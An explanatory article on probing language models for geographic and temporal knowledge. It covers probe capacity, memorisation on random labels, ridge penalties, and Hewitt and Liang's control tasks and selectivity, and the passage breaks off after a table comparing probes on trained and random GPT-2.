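# Do probes find maps in language models or make them? Probe capacity, control tasks and selectivity in tests of spatial and temporal knowledge

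## What a coordinate probe is and three ways its score can mislead

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and no engineer decides in advance what those numbers represent. Probing is one common way to find out. Researchers collect the numbers for many inputs, label each input with a known property, such as a word's part of speech or a city's latitude, and fit a small second model, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe predicts well on inputs not used to fit it, researchers usually conclude that the language model had the information. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this method in *Probing Classifiers* and found that a good score is much weaker evidence for that conclusion than the simple procedure suggests.

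Coordinates are attractive labels for a probe because an atlas gives their precise values and because anyone can compare a map of the probe's predictions with a real one.

### From "Caspian Sea" to a point on the map

Before a language model processes a name, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Caspian Sea", for example, might become "Cas", "pian" and "Sea". Of the place and person names examined in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), 97% span more than one token, with a median of three, under the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models.

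The model then looks up a fixed vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "Sea" is the same in "Caspian Sea" as in "Red Sea". A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors one layer at a time. In each layer, a step called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back, so the vector at "Sea" can come to differ between the two names. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of a name, because that is the first position where the vector can reflect the whole name. It has 4,096 entries in the smallest version of Llama-2, a family of openly released models from Meta, and 8,192 in the largest.

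Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran each name through the model and saved the last token's activation at every layer. For one layer this gives a table *A* with a row for each place and a column for each entry of the activation. A second table *Y* holds the true latitude and longitude of the same places. Fitting the probe means choosing a table of weights *W* so that *AW* comes close to *Y*:

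$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the squared errors of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, ridge regression, produces a linear probe, which predicts latitude as one weighted sum of the activation's entries and longitude as another. An MLP probe, which has a hidden layer between input and output, can also fit curved relations. The language model stays frozen in both cases, so fitting the probe doesn't change the activations.

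The researchers set some places aside before fitting the probe's weights, and the probe's score is its accuracy on those held-out places alone. λ also has to be chosen using only the training places, since choosing it to suit the held-out places would let them influence the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leaving out one training example at a time.

### Two ways to score four cities

R² is the share of a target's variance that the predictions account for. The example below uses four cities. Their true positions come from a public cities database, as sampled in *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), and are rounded here to whole degrees, with south and west negative. The predictions are invented.

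| City | True latitude, longitude | Predicted latitude, longitude | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 36, 140 | 36, 138 | 180 km |
| New York | 41, −74 | 38, −97 | 2,000 km |
| Shanghai | 31, 121 | 35, 105 | 1,550 km |
| São Paulo | −24, −47 | −10, −55 | 1,770 km |

The four true latitudes average 21 degrees. Guessing 21 every time would miss by 15, 20, 10 and 45 degrees, and the squares of those misses add up to 2,750. The predictions in the table miss by 0, 3, 4 and 14 degrees, and the squares of those misses add up to 221. So R² for latitude is 1 − 221/2,750, or 0.92. The same calculation for longitude gives 0.98. A perfect probe would score 1, one that did no better than guessing the average would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0.

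The median error takes the distances in kilometres, sorts them and picks the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two when their number is even. Here that is 1,660 km, roughly Berlin to Moscow. The distance is the one over the curved surface of the earth, which Chen and colleagues compute from latitudes φ, longitudes θ and the earth's radius *r*:

$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\tfrac{\Delta\varphi}{2} + \cos\varphi_1 \cos\varphi_2 \sin^2\tfrac{\Delta\theta}{2}}$$

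The same four predictions have an R² of 0.92 or 0.98 and a typical miss of 1,660 km, so R² alone can make a map look better than it is. R² is lenient here because it measures errors against the spread of the whole world, and almost any rough idea of where a city lies beats guessing the average place on earth. It can also be too harsh, because longitude wraps around at 180 degrees. A prediction of 179° west for a town at 179° east is off by 2 degrees on the globe but by 358 degrees in the calculation. Dates don't wrap around, and their median error is in years, but R² is still lenient whenever they span many centuries.

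### The claim

Gurnee and Tegmark used probes of this kind to recover the positions of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines from the activations of Llama-2, with an R² of about 0.9 for places worldwide. They took these results as evidence that such models learn something coherent that reflects the real world, rather than only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They concluded that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a compact internal model of whatever process produced the training data. An earlier wording, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted in a hostile reply, made the stronger claim of "literal world models". Even the milder claim requires more than a high score: the geography must come from the activations, and the activations must contain something like a map.

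People tend to raise objections to that inference together, but each implies a different source for the coordinates.

### Memorisation: the coordinates come from the probe's own store

A probe's capacity is the range of labellings it can fit, whatever the activations mean. A linear probe on Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights for each coordinate, and Gurnee and Tegmark themselves warn that this allows "substantial memorization". An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has about a million weights on the smallest Llama-2 model. If a probe is flexible enough to fit anything, a positive result can come from the probe's own expressive power, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). In the extreme case, the activation only identifies the place, and the probe's weights store the coordinates from the training set.

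A probe that only memorises its training items cannot predict the coordinates of new ones, so scoring on held-out items removes the crudest form of memorisation. The remaining problem is leakage, where a held-out item closely resembles a training item. To limit leakage, Gurnee and Tegmark kept New York locations in the same complex, such as the buildings of a university, on the same side of the split, and they divided songs, books and films by creator. They also changed names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

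Leakage is harder to avoid when the same word appears many times in both the training and test data, as in work on grammar. A probe can then do well by memorising word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives this as the reason for control tasks, which keep the inputs but replace the labels with arbitrary ones.

Allowing only weak probes helps with this problem but narrows what the test can detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a more expressive probe may give a better estimate of whether information is present at all, while a linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum can read it out. If a linear probe finds nothing, the information may still be present in another form.

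Using a linear probe does not solve the problem, because the excess flexibility can be in the activations. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, study vision models and start from a classical result that if a network computes enough features of its input, even random ones, some weighted sum of them will approximate any sufficiently smooth property of that input. A probe can therefore reach a high R² whether the property dominates the representation or takes up only a tiny share of it. This argument applies only partly to place names. A ball's position in an image is a fairly smooth function of the pixels, whereas the letters of "Caspian Sea" do not show where the sea is. Random features of the spelling should therefore not yield good coordinates for unfamiliar names, except to the extent that spelling reveals the language and hence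 the region. But the distinction between a property that a weighted sum can find and one that the representation is organised around applies to text as much as to images.

### The imposed map: the coordinates come from the labels

Gurnee and Tegmark describe this possibility in their own paper. Suppose the language model has a separate feature for membership of each country and nothing else that bears on location. In geometric terms, each country *c* has its own direction *u_c* of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and the activation of any place in that country contains *u_c*. Fitting a latitude probe to such activations would produce something like

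$$w = 36\,u_{\text{Japan}} + 38\,u_{\text{US}} + 35\,u_{\text{China}} - 10\,u_{\text{Brazil}} + \dots$$

When this is multiplied with the activation of any Japanese town, every term except the first vanishes, which leaves 36. The probe puts each place at the middle of its country. This rule produced the predictions in the table of four cities, which are rough midpoints of Japan, the United States, China and Brazil. That is how a predictor with only country-level information reached an R² of 0.92 and 0.98.

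In this scenario the language model doesn't represent where countries are relative to one another. Its direction for Japan is no closer to its direction for China than to its direction for Brazil. If the coordinates of Japan and Brazil were swapped in the probe's training data, the probe would fit them just as easily. The result is an imposed map, because the labels supply the arrangement of the countries and the model supplies only which country each place is in. A probe can produce a timeline in the same way from features for centuries.

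Ordinary held-out scoring does not reveal whether a probe has learned only which country each city is in and roughly where that country lies, because a random split that holds out Osaka still has Tokyo in the training set. Assigning each city a random position does not reveal it either, because that also destroys the pattern of countries. The probe fails on the random positions and succeeds on the real ones, so it appears to have found a map. Barenholtz compares each probe with an "oracle" that is given every place's true country and predicts that country's average coordinates, which shows how high a score country membership alone could produce. The more direct check is to keep a whole country out of the training data and see where the probe places it.

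The line between memberships and a map is not perfectly sharp, though. A model might also have features for continents, language areas and river basins, and with enough overlapping memberships, neighbouring places would have similar activations. The memberships would then have a spatial arrangement of their own. So it matters how coarse the features are, and whether the vectors for neighbouring countries are close together before a probe is trained on coordinate labels.

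### Word association: the coordinates come from the company a name keeps

The last objection is that even if the probe reads something real, and even if it has a geographic layout, a network can produce that layout without a model of the world. Barenholtz argues that places in one region share terms for language, culture and weather, and that writers describe historical figures in the vocabulary of their eras. A network that learns which words go together will therefore assign similar activations to neighbouring places and to contemporaries, and a probe can turn those similarities into coordinates. Marcus similarly points out that it doesn't take a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin appear in sentences about the same state.

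Before the Llama-2 results, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the models of their day, though larger models had more. They suggested that geography can come from "higher-order" co-occurrence, in which two towns never need to appear in the same sentence as long as the words around one resemble the words around the other. The natural test is to fit the same probe to static word embeddings instead of a language model. These embeddings assign each word one fixed vector learned from which words occur together.

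If fixed word vectors give similar scores, then decoding alone cannot show that a model has learned anything beyond the statistics of its text. The model may still have a map. A language model learns from text, so any map it has must derive from regularities in text, and a map learned this way is still a map. Barenholtz asks how large the advantage of language models over fixed vectors is, and whether it comes from a finer sorting of the same kind or from a structure that word associations do not supply. He does not claim that language models lack models of the world.

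Even if a probe does well on a country held out of its training data, word association could explain the score, since word vectors could in principle also place an unseen country near its neighbours. If a probe on a language model beats one on word vectors, the probe may still have imposed the map, because the model may simply be better at identifying which country a name belongs to.

### Decoding is not use

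Even if all three objections fail and the activations contain a real map that no simple word count would give, it is still unclear whether the language model uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the procedure. Researchers train the language model for its own task, then use it only to generate activations for a separately trained probe, so the probe's score contains no information about how the language model makes its own predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark concede this for their own probes, which might be adding up simpler features that the model actually uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make the same point about probes that detect truthfulness in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

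The Llama-2 map puts a fair number of North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose comments Marcus published, proposed asking the model for the distance from one of these cities to a city that the map places correctly. If the answer does not reflect the misplaced position, Davis takes that as evidence that the model is not using the map, and he would bet at very long odds on that outcome. But the Atlantic positions are the probe's output. If an activation leaves open whether a town is in Ohio or in England, a regression that minimises squared error does best by predicting a longitude somewhere between the two, which falls in the ocean. A model that gave the right distance might not be using its map, or its map might be more accurate than the one the probe recovered. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to change the activation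 itself and see whether the model's answers change with it.

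## Fitting arbitrary coordinates: how a probe memorises a few thousand entities

Memorisation is the easiest of these objections to quantify, because statisticians know how a linear probe behaves on random labels. If every place in the training data had a random latitude and longitude, a probe could still fit those coordinates fairly well, or perfectly with enough weights. Its predictions for new places would be worse than a constant guess. The gap between its scores on training places and new places depends mainly on how many weights it has per training place.

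### One equation for each place

Without the penalty, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares, which minimises ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² alone. Write *n* for the number of training places (the rows of *A*) and *d* for the number of entries in the activation (its columns). Setting the derivative to zero gives *AᵀAW* = *AᵀY*. If there are at least as many places as entries, and no column of *A* is a weighted sum of the others, this has a single solution:

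$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

Each place used to train a latitude probe gives one equation, with the probe's weights as the unknowns. If the activations have only two entries, (2, 1) for Tokyo and (1, 1) for New York, the probe must satisfy 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 36 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 41, and the weights −5 and 46 do so exactly. The weights −92 and 104 would fit false labels of −80 for Tokyo and 12 for New York just as exactly. If Shanghai, at 31 degrees north, has the activation (1, 2), the weights fitted to the true latitudes place it at 87 degrees north, and those fitted to the false ones place it at 116 degrees, which is not a possible latitude.

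The same thing happens at full size whenever there are at least as many weights as places and the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The equations then have a solution for any target values. A probe on the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 weights for each coordinate, so with 2,820 training cities it could fit the true coordinates, shuffled coordinates or random numbers, each with a training R² of exactly 1. Statisticians call such an exact fit interpolation.

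When there are more weights than places, infinitely many sets of weights fit the coordinates exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, the minimum-norm solution, *W* = *Aᵀ*(*AAᵀ*)⁻¹*Y*. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, note that ridge regression approaches this solution as λ shrinks to zero, and that gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, also reaches it on a least-squares problem.

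A probe cannot separate two places with the same activation, however many weights it has. The United States has 31 counties called Washington, and given only the name, the language model produces the same vector for all of them. For this reason, Gurnee and Tegmark removed duplicate names of American cities and counties, keeping a place that shared its name only if it had at least twice the population of the next largest place with that name.

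### What a probe scores on pure noise

For the general case, let the labels be random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², independent of one another and of the activations, and let the probe have no regularisation penalty.

When a probe has fewer weights (*d*) than there are places (*n*), its fitted values *AŴ* are weighted sums of the columns of *A*, so they lie in a *d*-dimensional slice of the *n*-dimensional space of possible label lists. Least squares gives the point in that slice closest to the actual labels. A list of *n* random numbers has, on average, a share *d*/*n* of its squared length inside any fixed *d*-dimensional slice, so the expected training R² on random labels is *d*/*n*. The only property of the activations this requires is that their columns are linearly independent, so it holds for real activations as well as invented ones.

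Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of world places has 39,585 entries. If four-fifths of them are used for training, *n* is about 31,700, and a probe on the smallest Llama-2 model would account for 13% of the variance of random coordinates. A probe on the largest model, whose activation vectors have 8,192 dimensions, would account for 26%.

The score on new places takes one more assumption, that the entries of the activations are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1. The prediction for a new place has no connection to that place's random label, so any variation in the predictions only adds error. The expected squared error is σ² plus the variance of the predictions, and that variance equals the squared length of the weight vector. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error for this setting,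 with or without a real signal in the labels. With the signal set to zero and the error turned into R², their formula gives

$$R^2_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{d}{n-d-1} \approx -\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & d < n-1 \\[2mm] -\dfrac{n}{d-n-1} & d > n+1 \end{cases} \qquad \gamma = \frac{d}{n}$$

where the lower line is for the minimum-norm fit. The table applies both results to sizes that occur in work on coordinates. BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two older language models, have activations with 768 entries.

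| Entries in the activation (*d*) | Training places (*n*) | Training R² on noise | R² on new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 31,700 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| 8,192 | 31,700 | 0.26 | −0.35 |
| 768 | 2,820 | 0.27 | −0.37 |
| 4,096 | 2,820 | 1 | −2.2 |
| 8,192 | 2,820 | 1 | −0.53 |

An R² of −0.15 means a squared error 15% larger than that of always guessing the mean. At −2.2 the squared error is more than three times as large. In the two bottom rows, the probe with twice as many weights has the smaller error. Belkin and colleagues show that the expected error becomes infinite when *d* is within one of *n* and falls again beyond that point, a pattern known as double descent. Near *d* = *n* the equations have barely enough unknowns, and the only solution often has huge weights of opposite sign, like the −92 and 104 above. When there are many spare entries, the minimum-norm solution spreads the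 fit over all of them, so the weights and the predictions for new places stay small.

The entries of real activations are strongly correlated, not independent Gaussian numbers. This matters less for probes with fewer weights than places, because Hastie and colleagues find that the error of unpenalised least squares in that range does not depend on the correlations between features. The error does depend on these correlations for probes that interpolate, so the last two rows are only a rough guide to what a language model's activations would give.

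Real coordinates are better modelled as a weighted sum of the activation, which accounts for most of a place's latitude, plus a remainder that the probe cannot predict, than as pure noise. By Belkin and colleagues' formula, fitting inflates the error from that remainder by the same factor as before. Suppose the best possible weights would reach an R² of 0.90 on world places. An unpenalised probe with 8,192 weights and 31,700 training places would then score about 0.93 on its training places and about 0.87 on new, unrelated ones. Memorisation raises the training score by 0.03 and lowers the score on new places by slightly more, so Gurnee and Tegmark's warning about memorisation applies directly to the fit on the training set.

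### What the penalty does to the noise

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes do have a penalty. With it, the solution becomes

$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. Adding λ*I* makes the matrix invertible even when there are more weights than places, so there is always a single answer. To see what the penalty does, break the table of activations into independent directions, from those along which the places differ most to those along which they hardly differ. Each direction has a strength *s*, called a singular value. Ridge regression computes the same fit as least squares along every direction and then multiplies it by *s*²/(*s*² + λ). Strong directions survive almost intact and weak ones nearly vanish. The sum of these factors,

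$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda}$$

is the probe's effective degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of free weights it still has. With four directions whose *s*² are 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 and a λ of 10, the factors are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09. Their sum is 2.5, so a probe with four weights behaves like one with two and a half. At λ = 0 the sum is the full count of independent directions, and as λ grows it falls towards zero. By then the probe predicts the mean for every place (researchers normally subtract the mean of the labels first and add it back at the end).

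For random labels, a larger penalty is always better. The table below gives approximate figures for the smallest Llama-2 model's 4,096 entries and 31,700 training places, again assuming independent entries with variance 1.

| λ | Effective degrees of freedom | Training R² on noise | R² on new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| 31,700 | 2,000 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 317,000 | 370 | 0.02 | −0.001 |

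Whether a probe ends up in the bottom row depends on how the researcher chooses λ. The training score cannot settle it, since it is highest with no penalty at all. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead fits the probe without one training place, predicts that place, repeats this for every place, and keeps the λ with the smallest average error. Nobody needs to refit the probe 31,700 times. With *H* = *A*(*AᵀA* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Aᵀ*, the table that turns labels into fitted values, the error on place *i* when it is left out is

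$$e_i^{\text{left out}} = \frac{e_i}{1 - H_{ii}}$$

where *e_i* is the ordinary training error. The diagonal entry *H_ii* measures how strongly a place's own label pulls its own fitted value, which is a fair definition of memorisation for a single place. These entries add up to the effective degrees of freedom. In the unpenalised probe on noise they average 0.13, and dividing by 0.87 turns a training R² of 0.13 into a leave-one-out R² of about −0.15. That matches the figure for new places in the table, and the researcher has obtained it without touching the test set.

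On meaningless labels, leave-one-out tuning selects larger and larger penalties until the probe predicts the mean everywhere or the penalty reaches the largest value on the researcher's list. Hastie and colleagues give the rule for the best penalty when entries are independent and have equal variance. In the notation used here, it is λ = *d*σ²/*r*², where *r*² is the squared length of the true weight vector. As the true signal fades, *r*² goes to zero, so the best penalty grows without limit. They also prove that, in the limit of large *n* and *d*, tuning by leave-one-out does as well as knowing the best penalty in advance. A properly tuned ridge probe on random coordinates should therefore score about 0 on new places, with small deviations due to chance.

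A probe can't reach an R² of 0.9 on held-out places by memorising individual coordinates if those places have nothing in common with the training ones.

### When a stored coordinate helps with a new place

Everything above assumes that each new place is a fresh draw, which is false if the test set contains copies of training places. An interpolating probe reproduces the label of every training place, so it also gets every copy right, even when the labels are random. If a fifth of the test places were copies with the same labels as their originals, and the probe had so many spare weights that its other predictions stayed near the mean, it would score about 0.2 on random coordinates.

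Near-copies are harder to remove than exact copies. Two buildings of one university share part of their name and have almost the same position, so their activations are probably alike, and a probe that has stored the position of one has nearly stored the other's. Gurnee and Tegmark's split prevents this leak between training and test data, but leave-one-out within the training set does not. When it holds out one building, the neighbouring buildings remain in the training data and make the held-out position easy to predict. Leave-one-out therefore underestimates the harm of memorising and may select too small a penalty, which slightly lowers the probe's score if the test set is clean.

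Shared name parts can mislead even without neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their world dataset has many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe that pushes every name ending in "railway station" towards Britain will be right about most new stations without any information about where each one is.

Entities in the same country are the extreme case of resemblance, and they make it possible for a probe to impose a map. Storing a latitude and longitude for each of about 200 countries uses only a small part of a linear probe's capacity. A ridge penalty does little to prevent this if activations vary strongly along the directions that encode country membership, because ridge regression barely shrinks the fit along such directions.

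### Probes with a hidden layer

Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP probe computes *W*₂ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ from an activation *x*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On the smallest Llama-2 model, *W*₁ connects 4,096 entries to 256 hidden units, which takes 1,048,576 weights, and *b*₁ adds 256 constants. The output layer adds another 514 numbers, for a total of about 1.05 million. A linear probe for latitude and longitude has 8,192 weights and two constants, so the MLP is 128 times larger. It has about 16 weights for every coordinate in a training set of 31,700 places. (Description-length methods make a probe pay for each of them in bits.)

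No simple ratio like *d*/*n* gives the training fit of an MLP probe on noise. The hidden layer changes during training, so the fitted values no longer lie in a fixed subspace, and the fit also depends on how long training runs. Hastie and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Zhang and others in which deep networks could fit their training data completely after random labels had replaced the real ones. They also note that stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty, which is the usual way to restrain an MLP probe. On held-out Llama-2 entities, the MLP usually scored within a few hundredths of the linear probe and sometimes lower, as one would expect if the extra capacity helped little with new names.

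Researchers still use MLP probes for coordinates, and they split their data in quite different ways. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, scattered 1,024 invented places at random over a map 100 kilometres square. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing between pairs of places. No sentence contained a coordinate. They fitted a probe with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, about 123,000 weights on this model, to 90% of the places and scored it on the remaining 10%.

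The comparison with the original Qwen model is close to a pure-noise experiment. That model had never seen the invented names, so the pairing of activations with positions was arbitrary. The probe had more than a hundred weights per training place and scored an R² of −0.01 for the east-west coordinate and −0.10 for the north-south one. Its mean error was 39.2 kilometres, compared with about 38 for always guessing the centre of such a map. After the model was trained on distances and bearings, the same kind of probe scored 1.00 on both coordinates, with a mean error of 1.2 kilometres. In a model that had seen only descriptions of shortest routes, the probe scored an R² of 0.89.

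This is good evidence that the MLP did not get its score by memorising places, but it does not show how much of the map the MLP constructed. Suppose the trained model held only each place's distances to a few landmarks. An MLP could calculate the place's coordinates from those distances, while a linear probe could only approximate them. The coordinates would then be the probe's calculation from information the model held. Xia and colleagues reduce this worry by finding strong correlations between distances in the raw activations and distances on the map, a comparison that needs no fitted probe.

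*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an MLP probe to pick up location information that a linear probe would miss. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on text from Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. To get the probe's inputs, they gave each model a description of a location, asked for the coordinates, and took the activation just before the answer at five layers. The probe had lower errors on the fine-tuned models than on the originals, which they read as a sign of more spatially organised activations.

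Chu and colleagues hold out whole squares of each city in their main experiments, but for the probe they split the training data at random, five times. A listing usually has several descriptions, all with the same coordinates, so a random split will often put some in the probe's training set and others in its test set. One listing near Santa Monica has six descriptions, two of which mention Main Street. The language models had also seen these descriptions paired with their locations during fine-tuning. The original models were probed on the same splits, so the probe's capacity alone can't explain why the fine-tuned ones did better. But the improvement could come from better memory for individual listings as easily as from a better map. Chu and colleagues describe no run with random labels. Giving each listing a random position, shared by all its descriptions, would show how much of the score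 comes from recognising the listing.

Outside geography, the train-test split can matter even more. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) used unpenalised least squares and a small MLP on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly, and the MLPs did no better. But the sentences draw on only 61 objects and six relations, so after a random split almost every object in the test set also appears in training. Each sentence also states the relation, so a probe can succeed by detecting which of six phrases occurred. The calculations for pure noise do not cover such data, because the same few words recur in both training and test sets.

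## Random labels for word types: the original control task and selectivity

In research on grammar, the same words recur in the training and test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorizing a label for each common word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can score this way. They trained the same probe on a second task that it can learn only by memorizing an arbitrary label for each word.

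### Building the task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated newspaper text. The real task is to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, a researcher

1. lists every distinct word in the text, called a word type;
2. draws one of the 45 tags at random for each type, with the odds set by how often each tag occurs in real text;
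3. gives every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence;
4. trains a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these tags, and scores it on held-out sentences.

The word "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". In the control task it might be labeled an adverb in both. The control task has the same possible tags as the real task, with matching frequencies, so a probe that always guesses the most common tag is about as accurate on either task.

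Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The random tags did not exist when the language model was trained, so the activations cannot contain them, and the probe has to learn the tag for each word type. It can still do well on held-out sentences, because most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences with the same random tag. Hewitt and Liang give the ceiling on accuracy as the share of test words whose type occurs in training, plus whatever correct guesses on the others add.

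Belinkov notes that this control task suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. A probe can learn the control task because the same words appear in both the training and test data. Coordinate probing lacks this repetition, since each place normally appears only once, in either the training set or the test set.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependency edge prediction, a harder task in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "the dog ran", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "ran". Sentences differ in length, so a random position would not work as a label. They instead randomly assigned each word type to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

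### What the probes scored on ELMo

The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model trained on 5.5 billion words. ELMo computes a fixed vector for each word from its spelling, then passes the vectors through two layers that process the sentence in both directions. The scores below are percentages for the first of those layers. Any hidden layers in the probes have 1,000 units each. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

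| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

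(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

The linear probe and the MLPs score within 0.1 points of each other on the real tagging task, but the MLPs are more than 20 points ahead on the control task. An MLP that can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word in running text could also have learned the real tags that way, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control score shows only that the MLP had the capacity to do this, not that it did so on the real task. The linear probe can also learn arbitrary tags. It gets 71.2% of them right, presumably because a small number of frequent words make up much of any text.

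Hewitt and Liang also compared the probes' errors. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often tagged the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. They guess that the MLP detected "ends like a plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them into one category. If so, the probe computed a category that the activations did not represent in that form.

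### Reducing what the probe can store

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best on tagging. It lowered the one-hidden-layer MLP's score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Hewitt and Liang also made the linear probe pass its input through ten numbers, and it scored 97.0 on the real task and 64.0 on the control, for a selectivity of 33.0.

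ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, so each of these two small probes has about 10,700 weights, arranged in the same way. The only substantial difference is that the MLP replaces negative numbers with zero at its ten hidden units. It learned 80.6% of the arbitrary tags, while the small linear probe learned 64.0%. The MLP also learned more of them than the full linear probe, which has about 46,000 weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier can memorise.

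Training on fewer sentences, 4,000 or 400 instead of 39,832, also raised selectivity on tagging, evidently because the probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to learn random labels. On dependencies, the same cut sharply lowered accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights as ridge regression does, was more useful there. It raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer MLP from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy on the real task fell from 92.3 to 90.5. Hewitt and Liang warn that each remedy works only within a narrow range of settings, so finding a selective MLP requires searching over them.

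Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the MLPs on tagging, to 4.1 with one hidden layer and 3.4 with two, but it helped the linear and bilinear probes. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test scores, and memorising creates little gap here. A stored tag for "company" is just as useful in a test sentence as in a training sentence, so a method that targets overfitting is unlikely to remove it.

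Hewitt and Liang still saw a use for MLP probes on the dependency task. Even after they had tuned the probes for selectivity, the two-layer MLP scored 92.8 against 91.0 for the bilinear probe. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. A researcher who insists on the most selective probe would miss that information.

### Two layers with nearly equal scores

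Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and had concluded that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also scored higher on the first layer (97.2, against 96.6 on the second), but its selectivity was lower there (26.0, against 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the tag.

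They added a network with ELMo's fixed word vectors but random, untrained layers on top. The linear probe scored 96.3 on it, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6, lower than on the second layer. A probe on the second layer can rely less on word identity, so more of its part-of-speech score must come from something that layer learned in training.

This is reasonable evidence about where the scores come from, but weaker evidence about which layer is better. The second layer is more selective only because its control score is lower, 65.2 against 71.2. Its score on the real task is slightly lower too. A layer that only blurred the identity of words would also gain selectivity. For the bilinear probe, Hewitt and Liang report selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, although they describe the second layer as more selective for every probe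 on both tasks.

### Whose memory does the control measure?

Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is true of the random labels, but the probe must also recognise each word from its activation, and some activations make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed how much this matters by running a tagging task and its control on the smallest GPT-2, then on a copy with its weights reset to random values. Besides the usual two probes, the paper tested a method with no separate classifier, which trains a prefix of extra input vectors that leads the frozen language model to output the tag itself. The scores are in per cent.

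| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, real | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
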